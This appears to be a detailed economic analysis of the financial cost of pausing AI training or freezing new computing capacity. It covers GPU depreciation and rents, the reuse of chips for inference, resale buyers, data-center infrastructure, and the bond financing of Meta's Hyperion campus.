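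According to Kahn, Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. Some of that research would continue in a pause, and other companies may divide their spending differently. But if their spending is similar to Anthropic's, inference would have to grow several times over to use the computing that a pause would free up. It might do so fairly soon, since Anthropic's cost of serving customers had more than doubled in a year, but it is much less clear that inference would keep growing at that pace without better models.

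None of this applies to a pause by a single developer. Rivals who are still training would want the extra chips, so the case for a cheaper pause seems correct here.

### No ratepayers

Electricity customers who had no other supplier paid for most of the Shoreham plant through their bills. AI companies have no such captive customers. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice, so the company could not recover the cost of a pause through a 40-year surcharge. In the case for a cheaper pause, investors who chose the risk would bear the loss and the public would pay nothing.

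That argument is about who bears the loss and doesn't change its size. It is also not entirely true. Kedrosky pointed out to Krugman that utilities invest to supply data centers and may raise ordinary customers' rates to cover the cost. Taxpayers could have to pay too. Duffy reported that in November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the company might need the government to "backstop" its debts if chips proved short-lived, though OpenAI quickly backed away from the remark. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*, Kedrosky (2026) concedes that he underestimated how intertwined the boom would become with government.

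A public rescue could buy something useful. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper written for a market collapse, proposes that Congress build a public cloud out of stranded data centers. In a pause, a government could buy computing for science or public services. Kshirsagar says the market for used chips lacks buyers from outside the industry, and the government would be one. Its purchase would raise the chips' salvage value, but taxpayers would bear a loss if the government paid more than the computing was worth to it.

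People who expect a costlier pause think owners would fight it harder because they have no ratepayers to cover their losses. No regulator can offer a cloud company a settlement like the one LILCO got for Shoreham, so the company must either accept the loss or oppose the pause. The Bayesian Investor post predicts "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause" and expects voters who fear for their jobs to push the other way.

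Owners would also have more to lose. Kshirsagar observes that regulators eventually limited what railroads and electric utilities could charge, while AI companies can set their own prices and may keep much more of the value they create. He is worried about concentrated profits, but the freedom to set prices also raises V(continue), whereas a utility that lost a reactor lost only a regulated return.

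Still, the industry's resistance isn't uniform. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Asking for these tools doesn't mean agreeing to a pause, and most of the signatories have no say over what the cloud companies and their lenders do.

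### A few rich owners

Shoreham and Midland left their owners badly short of money. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, and Nesov assumed that the tech giants would survive a slump. A company that doesn't urgently need cash can keep its chips, or use them for its own products, while prices are low, which would reduce the glut of used chips that Kshirsagar fears. Specialist GPU clouds don't have other profits to draw on, and their lenders might insist that they sell.

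Having so few owners is a problem because one decision affects all of them. Duffy reported in December 2025 that seven technology companies made up around 35% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. In McCluskey's model, a pause therefore pulls down the whole index, not just AI firms. About $3 trillion of market value disappeared in November 2026, and some people, including President Trump, blamed an election result that made AI regulation more likely. If they were right, the fall would be an early example of what a pause might do. MacCarthy and Klaus disagree, pointing out that AI shares had been falling for weeks before the vote because investors doubted that AI revenue would ever match the investment.

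A fall in share prices on this scale would probably reduce output by less than its size suggests. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, since most of the equipment comes from abroad, and by about 0.6% once he includes the accompanying stock-market gains. He expects roughly the reverse if the boom ends. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) finds that the falls in investment and imports could nearly cancel out, so the harm would come mainly through lower household wealth. It cites an estimate that people spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar their shares lose, so a $3 trillion loss would reduce spending by about $80 billion a year.

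These are forecasts for a crash, but a freeze on new capacity would stop the same investment and might well frighten the same shareholders. However, the research firm Capital Economics expects a pullback to slow growth without a recession if demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). A training pause would leave those services running, so it would be gentler than a crash in that respect, at least until customers began to want better models than those available.

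The owners may also be less wealthy than they appear. Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, draws on a Federal Reserve report to argue that the big technology companies have trillions of dollars of obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets. These include leases that have not started, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if an asset is later worth less than a set sum. Kedrosky told Krugman that some data center leases require a tenant who leaves early to pay roughly the present value of all the remaining rent. He said lenders look at the credit of a company like Google or Meta and don't much care what happens inside the building.

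Zitron's total shows that a rich company can be exposed to chips it doesn't own, but it isn't an estimate of losses, because the companies will get computing in return for much of the money. In a pause, the guarantees would be the most worrying part of this exposure. Nvidia has begun to support the future value of its chips, and SiliconANGLE warns that such arrangements tie chip makers, lenders and utilities together, so a failure might spread. A freeze on new capacity would cut Nvidia's sales, and if used chips also lost value, Nvidia would face claims on its guarantees in the same months.

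### The questions that divide the two sides

Most of the disagreement comes down to four matters of fact.

- What do older chips earn once they leave training? If inference pays nearly as well, the loss is small however much the chips cost. If everyone switches at once and rents fall to little more than the price of electricity, owners lose most of what they expected to earn.
- How much of a data center is truly fixed, and how long does it last? Nesov's refitting argument needs buildings and power connections that will suit chips nobody has designed yet. If they won't, the site ages along with its contents.
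- Who holds the loss? A hyperscaler with cash can wait for prices to recover. A GPU cloud that has borrowed against its chips may have to hand them to a lender, who will probably sell.
- How long does the halt last? A few weeks hardly matter to a chip with years of work ahead of it, while two idle years could destroy half its value. After a permanent halt, owners would at least know to stop buying. McCluskey chose two years, and one reader who replied to *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* thought that far too short to make AI safe and wanted to see the economics of a halt lasting decades. The two of them would need quite different estimates of what the chips are worth.

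## What older chips still earn, and whether inference could absorb them

The companies that own the most AI chips do not agree on how long the chips last. On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon (2026) attributed its change to faster development of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". The change increased Amazon's 2025 depreciation by $1.4 billion and reduced its profit by $1.0 billion. Meta's change reduced depreciation by $2.92 billion and increased profit by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs, a financial research service.

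### How long a chip lasts

The table gives the periods in the latest annual filings of five large owners, which Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compared.

| Company | Write-off period for servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five or six years | Some servers cut from six to five, January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most servers raised to 5.5, January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None reported for 2025 |
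| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six, fiscal 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five, January 2023 |

None of these companies gives a separate figure for GPUs. The periods cover servers and network equipment of every kind. As Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, points out, companies such as Amazon and Alphabet lengthened theirs between 2022 and 2024, when many data centers still ran mainly on ordinary processors. She expects companies that write off GPUs over six years to follow Amazon. (Microsoft lengthened another period in July 2026, from 15 years to 25, but PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that this one is for buildings.)

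Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, thinks all these periods are much too long. He puts the real life of an Nvidia system at two to three years. He estimates that big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). The choice of period has a large effect on profits, since $1 billion of servers adds $167 million to annual expenses if depreciated over six years and $333 million if depreciated over three. Burry calls the long periods fraud. Usvyatsky, who writes about accounting, disagrees, because under American rules each company estimates how long it will use its own equipment, and revising an estimate later doesn't make the first one fraudulent.

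Chris Brightman, who runs the investment firm Research Affiliates, also puts a chip's useful life at about three years, using a different method. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) describes his test, which counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, yearly depreciation and cost of capital. By his figures, an H100, the Nvidia chip that became the industry standard after its release in 2022, earned $36,000 in profit in its second year, a return of 137%. By its fourth year it was losing more than $4,400, a return of minus 34%. The chip still works at that age, but Brightman, like Kshirsagar, thinks scarce electricity pushes owners to replace it with a newer one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that chips last five to six years.

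During a pause, an owner gains by keeping a chip on as long as its rent exceeds the cost of running it. Brightman's test is the wrong one for this decision because it includes the purchase price, which is a sunk cost once the chip is installed. A four-year-old chip can therefore fail the test and still be worth running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and even if cooling and the rest of the server double that, an hour's electricity costs about 11 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and space add to the running cost.

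The shorter estimates of chip lifespan also make a pause look cheaper. A three-year-old chip has almost no value left for a pause to destroy if Burry is right, but if Jassy is right, it is good for another two or three years and its owner has more to lose.

### What older chips rent for

Rents are better evidence than write-off periods because somebody pays them. The table covers five Nvidia chips from three generations. The September rents come from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, as reported in the Korean press by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November rents come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column uses Ornn's estimates of what renters would pay now to book a chip for the fourth and fifth years from today.

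| Chip | Announced | Hourly rent, September 7, 2026 | Hourly rent, November 28, 2026 | Price for years four and five, as a share of the one-month price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | – | – | 74% |
| H100 | 2022 | $3.28 | $2.95 | 47% |
| H200 | 2023 | $4.56 | $6.88 | 33% |
| B200 | 2024 | $6.75 | $9.52 | 31% |
| B300 | 2025 | – | $10.85 | 43% |

H200 rents rose by 51% between the two dates and B200 rents by 41%. EconoTimes does not name its index, so the two sets of figures may not match exactly. H100 rents fell by 10% but were still above their early August level of $2.69. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that short-term A100 rents rose by 20% between March and September 2026. By then, providers were offering 13% more A100 capacity, and customers were renting 90% of it, up from 74%.

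Published rents for the same chip can differ a lot. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing the two directly. The index gives more weight to large rentals, which presumably get discounts, while the advertised figure is the median of 36 listings for customers who want a chip on demand. Completed rentals are the better guide to a halted chip's value, because an owner can list a chip at any price without finding a customer.

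These rents are well above what Brightman's figures imply. If his 34% loss is a share of that year's costs, an H100 in its fourth year costs about $13,000 and brings in about $8,500, or roughly $1 an hour. The oldest H100s are now more than four years old, and the going rent is almost three times that hourly figure.

Longer contracts also suggest that older chips keep earning. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported in August 2026 that CoreWeave had agreed to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched them. In 2025 CoreWeave had also rented out a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price as soon as their first contract ended. The A100 deal is weaker evidence than the launch date suggests, because CoreWeave probably bought most of its A100s well after 2020. Its *2025 Annual Report* gives its revenue for 2023 as only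 $229 million. The A100s may therefore be six or seven years old when the contract ends, which would still be at least twice the useful life Burry assumes.

Most of the people who supply this evidence have a financial interest in it. CoreWeave rents out chips, borrows against them and reports higher profits if they last longer. Nvidia sells chips, and its finance chief says that six-year-old A100s are still running at full capacity. Amazon also rents out chips, including some it designed. Ornn sells price data, and its prices for future years are analysts' estimates at which nobody has promised to trade. Burry, who argues the other side, is a short seller, so he profits when share prices fall.

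The bigger difficulty is that all these rents reflect a shortage. 정 attributes the rise in September to companies renting H100s because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips. Jassy wrote that Amazon's cloud business was selling capacity as fast as it could install it and still had "unserved demand". Today's rents are a fair guide to what one developer could earn by renting out its training chips while everyone else carried on. They are a much less reliable guide to earnings in an industry-wide pause, which would end the shortage on its first day. High rents also increase how much a chip's owner could lose, because a chip that earns a high rent now has a high V(continue).

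### Moving a chip from training to inference

A language model consists mostly of a list of numbers called parameters. To train it, chips calculate the model's predictions for a batch of text, work backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and then update all the parameters. Inference requires only the first step. For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and inference about two. Training also takes more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store the parameters, the corrections to them and a running history of those corrections. Inference requires two bytes per parameter, or half a byte if the developer compresses the model. A model with a trillion parameters therefore occupies about 16 terabytes during training and between 0.5 and 2 terabytes in use.

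A cluster that can train a model has more than enough memory to run it. Inference can use the same chips, servers, cooling and power supply, and the same fast connections between chips within a rack. The operator has to load a finished model and different software, but doesn't have to rebuild anything.

In a switch from training to inference, the network between racks loses most of its purpose. Tens of thousands of chips may train one model together, and after each batch they must combine their results before any of them can start the next. One slow connection delays them all, so developers pay for very fast links across the whole building. In inference, one copy of a model usually fits in a server or a rack, and the copies exchange little data. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, networking, storage and control machines make up about 30% of the computing equipment, or a fifth of the cost of a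 campus. Inference still needs some of each, so a switch would waste less than a fifth of that cost.

Distance from users matters less than the usual advice to place inference near cities suggests. Light takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer. Reliability may matter more. A training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, but an outage during inference leaves paying customers without answers. A campus with little backup power might therefore have to add some or take work that can tolerate interruptions.

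Memory limits older chips. To produce each token, a chip must read every parameter the model uses for that token, so the speed of an answer depends on how fast the chip can read its memory. The model also has to fit in the memory of the chips running it. The larger version of the A100 holds 80 gigabytes and a B300 holds 288, so a trillion-parameter model compressed to 500 gigabytes would fit on two B300s but need seven A100s. A typical server has eight A100s, and the eighth would leave little room for the data stored for each conversation, which grows with the conversation's length. The A100 also can't calculate directly in the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that newer chips use to save time.

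Smaller and sparser models suit the A100 better. Ornn compared the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model that uses only 5.1 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token. At full use, a million tokens of output cost $0.12 on a rented A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200, though the A100 and H100 results come from different setups. On an older model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters for each token, the cost was $0.16 on the B200 and an estimated $0.28 on the A100. The research firm Alpine Macro told investors that software updates can make an A100 two to three times faster than it was at launch, and that Google still keeps its own seven- and eight-year-old chips fully busy.

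The A100 costs less per token than the B200 on the sparse model, gpt-oss-120b, only because its rent is so low, and a pause could erase that advantage. Developers do most of their training on new chips, so an industry-wide pause would mainly release new chips into inference. If B200 rents halved, the B200's cost on this model would fall to about $0.075 per million tokens, and A100 owners would have to cut their rents by more than a third to match it. The training chips would switch to inference easily, and the older chips already doing inference would be the first to lose customers.

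Reinforcement learning is already partly inference, because the model has to generate attempts at each task before the developer can train on them. If the developer trained once on every token, generation would account for two of every eight operations, or a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a larger share of the time, because a chip generating text spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. If the chip reached 10% of its top speed when generating and 40% when training, generation would take 57% of the time. Developers also discard attempts that teach the model nothing, which raises the share further.

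This makes the switch to inference easier, but it hurts the owners of older chips. Ornn names three kinds of work that can run on the cheapest hardware because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer: long-running AI agents, large batches of tests, and reinforcement learning. Developers do a lot of the testing, and all of the reinforcement learning, to build new models. A training pause would therefore remove some of the demand that keeps six-year-old chips in use, even though nobody would start training a leading model on them today.

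### How much inference would have to grow

Anthropic spends about 80% of its computing budget on research and future models and 20% on serving customers, according to its accounts, which are still the most detailed guide to how a developer divides this spending. The industry as a whole probably uses a larger share of its chips for inference, because Meta runs AI to choose what appears in people's feeds, and Google and Microsoft put it into search and office software. These uses would continue during a training pause. The table below shows how long inference would take to fill all the computing capacity if training stopped completely and rents stayed the same. It uses two starting points for inference's current share, Anthropic's 20% and a guess of 50% for the whole industry.

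| Inference demand | Supply of computing | If inference starts at 20% | If inference starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | Fixed | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| Grows 50% a year | Fixed | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| Grows 25% a year | Fixed | 7.2 years | 3.1 years |
| Doubles every year | Grows 50% a year | 5.6 years | 2.4 years |
| Grows 50% a year | Grows 50% a year | Never | Never |

Supply could easily grow by half each year if a pause stopped only training. Jassy expects Amazon's cloud business to double its power capacity by the end of 2027, and each new generation of chips does more with the same power. At that rate, even with a doubling of inference, a surplus like Anthropic's would outlast many chips.

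Inference has recently been growing at the top of this range or above it. Anthropic's cost of serving customers more than doubled in a year. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, processed more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in all its earlier years combined, though tokens overstate the growth in computing because each one takes less computing to produce over time. But developers were releasing better models throughout that period, and nobody has seen how fast demand grows when they stop.

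Demand for inference will probably keep growing for a while. Many customers already choose models that are well behind the best. Ornn found that at matched scores on a test of intelligence, the cheapest freely downloadable model did a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. Companies take years to rebuild their work around a new tool, so much of the demand for today's models hasn't arrived yet. Developers that can't train a better model can get better answers from an old one by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts, both of which use more inference. Alpine Macro argues that for inference "chip quantity can substitute for cutting-edge quality", which would help an industry with too many chips.

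But much of the recent growth came from work that earlier models couldn't do, such as long programming tasks. Once customers were using today's models for everything those models can do, growth would slow. It seems safer to expect several years of growth below the recent pace than either a collapse or continued doubling every year.

### How a pause would change rents

A pause would affect rents in three ways. Training demand would disappear, inference demand would grow more slowly without better models, and existing chips would take longer to become obsolete if newer ones arrived more slowly or not at all. The first effect would be immediate, while the other two would build up over years, so the net effect on rents depends on how long the pause lasts as well as on what it stops.

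The immediate fall in rents depends on how strongly users respond to cheaper computing. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. Let *s* be the share of computing that goes to inference before the pause. Rents have to fall until inference uses everything, and if elasticity is constant,

new rent ÷ old rent = s^(1/e)

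If *s* is 50% and *e* is 1, rents halve. At an elasticity of 1, users spend the same total however much the price falls, so all the chips together earn what the inference chips earned before. If *e* is 2, rents fall by only 29%. If *s* is Anthropic's 20%, rents fall by 80% when *e* is 1 and by 55% when *e* is 2. Rents can't stay below the cost of power and upkeep for long, because owners would switch chips off. Some owners wouldn't feel the fall immediately. CoreWeave's contracts generally run for one to six years, and most are take-or-pay, so many of its customers would keep paying the old price for chips they no longer needed.

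Ornn's prices for future years roughly indicate how fast chips age without a pause. A B200 is worth 31% as much in the fourth and fifth years as it is now, a fall of about 25% a year. The annual fall is 17% for an H100 and 7% for an A100, which has already lost most of the value it had to lose. These falls also reflect some easing of the shortage, so obsolescence alone must reduce value more slowly.

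The table compares the pauses by the present value of a hypothetical chip's earnings. The chip has four years of work left, earns $10,000 in rent in the first year and costs $1,500 a year to run. Without a pause, its rent falls by 20% a year as newer chips arrive. The assumptions are a discount rate of 10%, an inference share that starts at half of all computing, an elasticity of 1 and pauses that last all four years. In the single-developer pause, the developer's training accounts for 5% of demand.

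| Kind of pause | What happens to the rent | Value of the chip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Falls 20% a year | $21,200 | – |
| Single-developer pause | Drops 5%, then falls 20% a year | $19,900 | $1,300 |
| Industry-wide training pause | Halves, then falls 20% a year | $8,000 | $13,200 |
| Freeze on new capacity, inference growing 25% a year | Halves, then rises 25% a year | $19,200 | $1,900 |
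| Freeze on new capacity, inference not growing | Halves and stays there | $12,200 | $9,000 |
| Full shutdown | Stops | Close to zero | $21,200 |

If only one developer pauses, all three effects are small. Rivals keep training, their models keep attracting users, and chips age at the usual rate. A 5% fall in rents would be hard to notice in a market where H100 rents rose 22% in a month. The two real pauses fit this. H100 rents rose sharply in the weeks after OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had stopped some of its training. In late November, the month of Anthropic's delay, rents were rising for three of the four chips that EconoTimes follows. However, both companies kept most of their chips busy, so this is a mild test.

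The main effect of an industry-wide training pause is the loss of training demand. In the example, rents halve on the first day, and new chips keep arriving to compete for the remaining inference work. Chip makers and their customers would probably respond by cutting orders. If they cut enough to stop rents falling further, the loss would be $9,000, the same as in a freeze with flat demand, instead of $13,200.

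A freeze on new capacity starts with the same drop, but slower aging then helps the owner. With no new chips, growth in inference raises the rent on old ones each year. By the fourth year, the chip in the example earns almost $9,800, compared with $5,100 without a pause. Power also becomes less of a threat. Brightman expects chips to fail after three years because a better chip could use their electricity, and in a freeze there is no better chip to buy.

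This recovery depends on inference starting with a large enough share of computing. If inference is only 20% of computing, the chip's rent drops to $2,000. In an industry-wide training pause, the chip would be worth about $600, and its owner would switch it off after two years. In a freeze with inference growing 25% a year, it would be worth about $4,600, a loss of almost 80%. The chip's value therefore depends more on whether the split is Anthropic's or an even one than on which of the two kinds of pause occurs.

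The length of a freeze would also affect what older chips earn. If it ended after two years, developers would return to a market that had received no new chips, and old ones might rent for as much as before the freeze, or more. But chip designers would presumably have kept working, and rents would fall quickly once the first much better chips were delivered.

A full shutdown stops inference as well as training, so the owner can only use the chip for non-AI computing, send it to a country outside the ban, or store it. Slower aging is then the only effect that helps the owner. A stored chip loses little value while nobody can buy a newer one, so the owner could recover a good part of the $21,200 if the shutdown is short.

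### Who would buy the chips

Kshirsagar's objection to resale is that the buyers and sellers of used chips are mostly the same companies. This objection is strongest when everyone has stopped training. Most buyers' best use for a chip would then be inference, which the seller could have done too, and the buyer would also have to pay to move and install the chip. Resale therefore can't raise the value of chips in general.

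Resale prices were low even in a growing market. The Wall Street Journal found that H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Rents have risen since that December 2025 report and have probably raised resale prices too, but a buyer seems unlikely to pay more than half the new price in a pause that had just halved the rent.

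A large group of buyers from outside the industry would change this. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, miners all lost their main use for graphics cards at once, but they could still sell the cards to gamers at steep discounts. Gamers can't use a B300, because it has no display output and Nvidia sells it in liquid-cooled racks and multi-chip servers that need industrial power. CoreWeave's annual report, explaining why the company tracks its property and equipment by country, says many of these assets "cannot be readily moved and are relatively illiquid".

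Scientists are the most natural outside buyers, but they would want the older chips. Simulations of weather or materials often need high-precision 64-bit arithmetic. The A100 and H100 are good at it, but Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit speed to a small fraction of the H100's to make room for AI. The newest chips, which a pause would release in the greatest numbers, are therefore the least useful to scientists. Research budgets are also tiny compared with hyperscalers' spending.

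China is the one place with enough demand to absorb a large surplus. Alpine Macro calls Chinese appetite for AI chips "insatiable" and expects the black market to keep supplying what legal sellers can't. If only American developers paused, Chinese developers would pay well for their idle chips, but they would use them for training, which would defeat the purpose of the pause. The American government is already making such sales harder. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had told its partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while Washington tightened its controls. If Chinese developers joined the pause, they would have surplus training chips of their own.

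The remaining buyers are AI companies with customers and cash but too few chips. There are many of these during a shortage, so a single developer that paused could easily find one. In an industry-wide pause, the most likely buyers are hyperscalers, which could buy cheap chips from struggling GPU clouds and wait for inference to grow, much as ST Telemedia did with Global Crossing's cables. Unlike cables, the chips would be getting older while the hyperscalers waited, so they would bid far less in a training pause than in a freeze.

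## Which parts of an AI data center are long-lived and fixed in place

About a third of the cost of an AI campus goes on things that nobody can load onto a truck: the buildings, most of the cooling, and the equipment that brings in power. A training pause would not necessarily empty them, because a cluster that switches to inference can stay where it is. The fixed parts lose value when the chips inside them earn less. They lose far more if the owner switches the chips off, moves them, or does not replace them when they wear out. (The hourly rent for a chip already pays for the site around it, so an owner that has both shouldn't count a fall in the site's value on top of the fall in rent.)

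### How long the parts last

According to Cleary Gottlieb, data center buildings last for decades and chips last about seven years on average, though some people believe chips could last as little as three years. The other lifespans in the table are typical engineering figures.

| Part | Typical working life | Can the owner move it? | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 3–7 years | Yes | Inference and other computing |
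| Backup batteries and generators | 5–15 years for batteries, 20–30 for generators | Yes | Factories, hospitals, other data centers |
| Cooling equipment | 15–25 years | Partly, but the pipework stays | Other data centers with dense racks |
| Building | Several decades | No | Other data centers, or storage at a much lower rent |
| Substation and transformers | 30–40 years | Transformers, at some cost | Any large electricity user nearby |
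| Grid connection | As long as the site keeps paying for it | No | Any large electricity user on the site |
| Dedicated gas plant | 25–30 years or more | Turbines, partly | The grid, if the plant has a connection |

The building is harder to reuse than its long life suggests. Racks of ordinary processors used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts each, and air was enough to cool them. Van Nieuwerburgh puts a modern AI rack at 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, which is too much for air, so builders pipe liquid to the chips. A 200 MW campus therefore holds about 2,000 racks. If the owner leased the halls to a company with ordinary servers, 2,000 racks at 10 kilowatts each would use 20 MW, a tenth of the power and cooling the owner had paid for. The tenant might fit more racks, but it would also have to add air cooling.

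Existing halls may need upgrades to take future AI racks. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans for a 600-kilowatt rack. A hall designed for 120-kilowatt racks would need heavier cables, more pipes and perhaps a stronger floor to take one. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warns that some tenants may move to newer and cheaper facilities instead of renewing leases on older ones.

A pause on new chips would slow this kind of aging, because halls built for today's racks would remain suitable for longer. A training pause that didn't restrict chip sales would not slow it, because new racks would keep getting denser, and the owner would have less income to pay for a refit.

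A refit has no standard price because the cost depends on how much of the cooling and wiring the owner can keep. As a rough guide, a new building costs about $11 million per MW. If a refit costs half as much, refitting a 200 MW campus would cost $1.1 billion. The computing equipment to fill it costs about $5.6 billion, so the refit would add about a fifth to the cost of a new generation of chips. These numbers support Kedrosky's claim that chips are most of the cost and Nesov's claim that the site is usually worth reusing.

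### What a powered site is worth

The strongest reason to refit an old site is that it already has electricity. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than three in 2008. The firm calls power, rather than capital, the main constraint on building data centers.

The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of a year's delay works out at more than $5 million per MW, which gives a rough value for a grid connection. A site that saves its buyer a three-year wait could therefore be worth about $15 million per MW, more than a new building costs. At that price, a developer could sensibly buy an old data center, strip it to the walls and refit it, just for its grid connection.

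TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which mined cryptocurrency, now provide AI firms with buildings and power. They could make the switch because their sites had electricity. Machines built to mine bitcoin can't run AI models, so only the sites kept their value.

It is harder to judge how much of that value would survive a pause, because AI is a large part of the reason that power is scarce. Cleary Gottlieb cites an estimated US power shortfall of 45 GW through 2028, and a government forecast that data centers will use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by then. If an industry-wide pause led developers to cancel new campuses, the queue for connections would shorten and the premium for a connected site would shrink. The Carnegie estimate also depends on a campus opened today finding customers, which a pause would put in doubt.

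A freeze on new capacity protects existing data centers from new competitors. New York has done this on a small scale since July 14, 2026, when it suspended environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year. But if a freeze also stops chip purchases, the owner of an empty powered site has no chips to put in it. The site would then keep its value only for use after the freeze or by another heavy user of electricity.

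Dedicated power plants are harder to reuse than grid connections. A developer that can't wait five years for a grid connection may build a gas plant beside its campus. If the campus then goes idle, the plant can't supply another customer without a grid connection, which could take the same five years the developer built the plant to avoid. The owner could sell the turbines, which manufacturers have recently had long backlogs of orders for, but it would lose the foundations, the gas pipeline and much of the installation cost.

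### Hyperion, step by step

Promises to pay can last much longer than chips, as at Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta (2025) announced in October that a joint venture would own the campus, with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl holding 80% and Meta 20%. The venture would spend about $27 billion on buildings and "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure", excluding chips. Van Nieuwerburgh gives the capacity as about 2 GW, so the fixed parts cost about $13.5 million per MW, close to his figure for a typical campus. On his estimates, the computing equipment to fill it would cost another $56 billion.

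The venture borrowed $27 billion through bonds that mature in 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh values the project at about $30 billion, so debt covers roughly 90% of it. He explains that much of a hyperscaler's own money goes into chips, while outside lenders finance the buildings and power. Most of the debt therefore finances the parts that are long-lived and fixed in place.

Meta will rent the whole campus once it is complete, which should be in 2029. The first lease lasts four years, and four renewals would take Meta to 2049. At each renewal it can give up all or part of the campus. A set of chips also lasts about four years, so Meta can decide whether to keep the campus about as often as it has to replace the chips.

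Few lenders would finance a building for 20 years based on a four-year lease, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves all or part of the campus, the venture puts that property up for sale. If it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

Suppose a long industry-wide pause leads Meta to leave when the first term ends in 2033, after paying four years of rent. If the venture repays its bonds like a mortgage, in equal yearly amounts from 2029 at their yield of 6.58%, it needs about $2.5 billion a year. Meta's rent must cover at least that, so Meta pays about $10 billion over the first term, and the venture still owes about $24 billion when it ends. Meta's announcement gives no dollar figure for the guaranteed minimum or the cap, so the table assumes a minimum equal to the remaining debt and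 a cap of $15 billion.

| Sale price in 2033 | Shortfall | Meta pays | Bondholders are short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $19 billion | $15 billion | $4 billion |

Until the payment reaches the cap, Meta bears the fall in the campus's value much as if it owned the buildings. Renewing would not save it money. Another 16 years of rent at $2.5 billion a year is worth about $24 billion in 2033, so Meta would pay the same sum by staying as by leaving, but would keep any use it found for the campus. The cap helps Meta only if the site turns out to be worthless.

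A shorter pause would not trigger the guarantee. Meta can't leave before 2033, so during a two-year pause starting in 2030, Meta would pay about $5 billion in rent whether or not it had work for the campus. It could still run inference there, which would cover some or all of the rent.

Bondholders would rely first on Meta's rent, then on the sale, then on the guarantee. The sale is the least reliable of the three, because a pause that drove Meta out would probably have put off other bidders too. The rent and the guarantee depend on Meta's ability to pay. Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta, which suggests that it was judging Meta's credit more than the market for empty data centers in Louisiana. Investors still asked for a yield at least one percentage point higher than Van Nieuwerburgh thinks they would have charged Meta directly.

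The guarantee ends in 2045, four years before the bonds mature, but two things limit the risk in those years. If Meta renews its lease in 2045, it owes rent until 2049. And if the debt is repaid like a mortgage, the venture would have only about $8 billion left to repay in 2045.

The period before 2029 is a bigger concern. The guarantee covers years of operation, and Meta's leases begin only when construction is complete. Cleary Gottlieb points out that if a developer can't finish a facility on time and on budget, the lease and any guarantee attached to it may never take effect. A training pause would let construction continue, but a freeze on new capacity that stopped work at a half-built campus could leave its lenders with neither rent nor a guarantee. They would then have to rely on whatever the sponsors had promised about completing it.

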